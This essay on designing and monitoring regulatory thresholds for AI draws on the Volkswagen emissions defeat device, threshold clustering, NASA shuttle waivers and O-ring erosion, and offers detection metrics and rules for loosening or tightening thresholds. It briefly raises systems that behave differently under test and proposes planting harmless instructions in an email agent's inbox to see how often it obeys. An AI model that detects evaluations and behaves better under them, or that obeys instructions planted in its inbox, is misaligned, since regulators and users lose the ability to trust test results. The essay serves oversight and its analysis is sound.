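Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised the official emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had reported the gap in 2014, after driving cars with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and another 5 to 20 times, though both had met it in the laboratory. The laboratory's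 instruments were accurate, but the cars ran in a different configuration there than on the road.

Companies can also avoid a duty by staying just below a threshold, which may be legal. French firms take on many extra obligations when they reach 50 employees. A 2016 study by the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that firms cluster just below that size and drop sharply in number at 50. Some firms may stay smaller and others may under-report their staff, but the clustering alone is not enough to tell which. An AI developer could likewise plan a training run just under the European Union's computing threshold.

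Different countermeasures suit different kinds of avoidance:

- **Unannounced tests** help when a company prepares specially for an inspection. They would not have caught Volkswagen's software, which recognised the test itself, so the tester also has to make the conditions look like ordinary use.
- **Independent testers** should get the product as a customer would, by buying a car from a dealer or opening an ordinary account. The developer then cannot supply a special version.
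- **Several measures** are harder to manipulate together than one, although each extra test adds false alarms.
- **Checks in use** compare the test result with what happens afterwards. A regulator could plant harmless instructions in an email agent's real inbox and see how often it obeys.

Srivastava would reserve part of the monitoring budget for audits of randomly chosen systems, so that monitoring is not limited to places where problems have already appeared.

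Detection deters only if the penalty is large enough. If breaking the rule gains a company G, the penalty is F and the chance of detection is q, a company that cares only about money will comply when

- q × F > G

If a violation yields a gain of $2 million and the fine is $40 million, the expected fine exceeds the gain when the detection rate is above 5 percent. A regulator can also increase the penalty without a larger fine, for instance by suspending the agent's access to customer records until it passes a new test.

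### Measuring whether a rule works

A regulator can judge a rule by five measures, if it starts keeping records on the first day:

- **Firing rate:** the number of cases that trigger the duty, divided by all cases tested.
- **Waiver rate:** the number of waivers, divided by the number of times the duty applied.
- **False alarms:** the share of flagged systems that turn out to be safe. Someone has to investigate them, because a system that never runs has no record of harm or safety.
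- **Misses:** the share of systems that pass and turn out to be dangerous. Waiting for accidents will find only some of them, so the regulator should audit a random sample of passes.
- **Time to compliance:** how long it takes to carry out the duty, counting cases that are still open. If agencies fix 60 of 100 flaws in two days and leave 40 unfixed for a year, the average for the closed cases is still two days.

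Suppose a rule covers 1,000 AI agents and flags 40, of which investigators find 10 dangerous and 30 safe. Three-quarters of the flags are false alarms, which is a reason to loosen the rule. Auditors also test a random 100 of the 960 agents that passed and find 2 dangerous. That suggests the rule missed about 19 dangerous agents and caught only about a third of the total, which is a reason to tighten it. Because the sample is small, the Wilson interval for the number missed is wide, from roughly 5 to 67. The regulator should enlarge the audit before moving the threshold in either direction.

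Some patterns deserve investigation even when nobody has complained, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule never fires | The threshold is out of reach, or people have learned to pass the test | Companies fix problems before the test, or there is little danger at present | Audit systems that passed, and run the test on one known to be dangerous |
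| Every case gets a waiver | The duty has become advice | The rule catches a harmless kind of case that its author did not foresee | Have an outsider read the reasons, and check what happened after each waiver |
| Results cluster just below the threshold | Companies are manipulating the measurement | Companies have made real improvements and stopped once they complied | Repeat the tests independently and under different conditions |
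| Old waivers pile up | The organisation has grown used to known dangers | Nobody has deleted waivers for equipment that has since changed | Make the owner justify each waiver again or close it |

American bank capital rules, which seldom applied until the financial crisis, illustrate the innocent explanation in the first row. The space shuttle's waivers illustrate the last row. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* says a newspaper reported after the Columbia accident that the shuttle had flown with twice as many waivers for flaws in critical systems as Challenger had. NASA then reviewed the waivers and removed outdated ones. Wayne Hale, the programme's deputy manager, said the remaining ones would keep managers' attention on real problems. Some of the waivers were therefore merely out of date, but outdated waivers make it easier to overlook one that matters.

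### Changing the threshold

NASA and Thiokol originally expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings, so the acceptable amount of erosion was zero. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded a ring by 0.053 inches. According to the Presidential Commission, Thiokol later calculated that such erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and found in a laboratory test that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. NASA approved flights based on that small margin. In April 1985, a ring lost 0.171 inches, exceeding both figures.

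Each step had an engineering argument behind it, and new evidence sometimes does show that a threshold is too strict. But the people making these arguments had a launch schedule to keep. It would be safer if someone without a pending case decided whether to change a threshold, and if a looser threshold applied only to cases that begin afterwards. Anyone who cannot wait can ask for a waiver, which at least gets counted.

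Loosening and tightening may need different procedures because their mistakes have different costs. Where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in the invented example of the 100 systems, a regulator might use these rules:

| | Tightening | Loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The regulator alone | The regulator, with the agreement of an independent panel |
| Evidence | A credible sign that systems below the threshold are dangerous | Independent tests of systems between the old and new thresholds, and a record of false alarms |
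| Notice | None in an emergency, otherwise several months | Several months, with published reasons and time for objections |
| Pending cases | The new threshold applies if the danger is immediate | The old threshold applies |
| Safeguard against error | An emergency change lapses after 90 days unless the regulator confirms it | An automatic review follows after a set number of cases |

The case for making thresholds easier to tighten than to loosen is weaker when the harm is modest and compliance is expensive. A large developer may lobby for a tighter threshold that it can afford to meet but its smaller rivals cannot. And if hardly anyone can comply with the new threshold, the regulator will have to issue so many waivers that the old one might have protected people better.

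A threshold that is too hard to change can stay in force after it is outdated, as OSHA's chemical limits have. AI tests become outdated much faster than those limits did, so a drafter can set a review date and list events that prompt an earlier review, such as a faulty benchmark or a year in which nothing triggers the rule. CISA had a good reason to replace its patching orders, because it found that its earlier triggers missed important flaws. Anthropic's decision to lengthen its testing interval after missing a deadline is harder for outsiders to judge, because a company that wanted to excuse itself would have done the same.

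A regulator can check a proposed threshold by applying it to past cases and publishing which decisions would have changed. If the new value would have released twenty systems that later proved safe and none that proved dangerous, that supports loosening the threshold. If its main effect would be to release the one system now awaiting a decision, the regulator should keep the current threshold until that case is decided.
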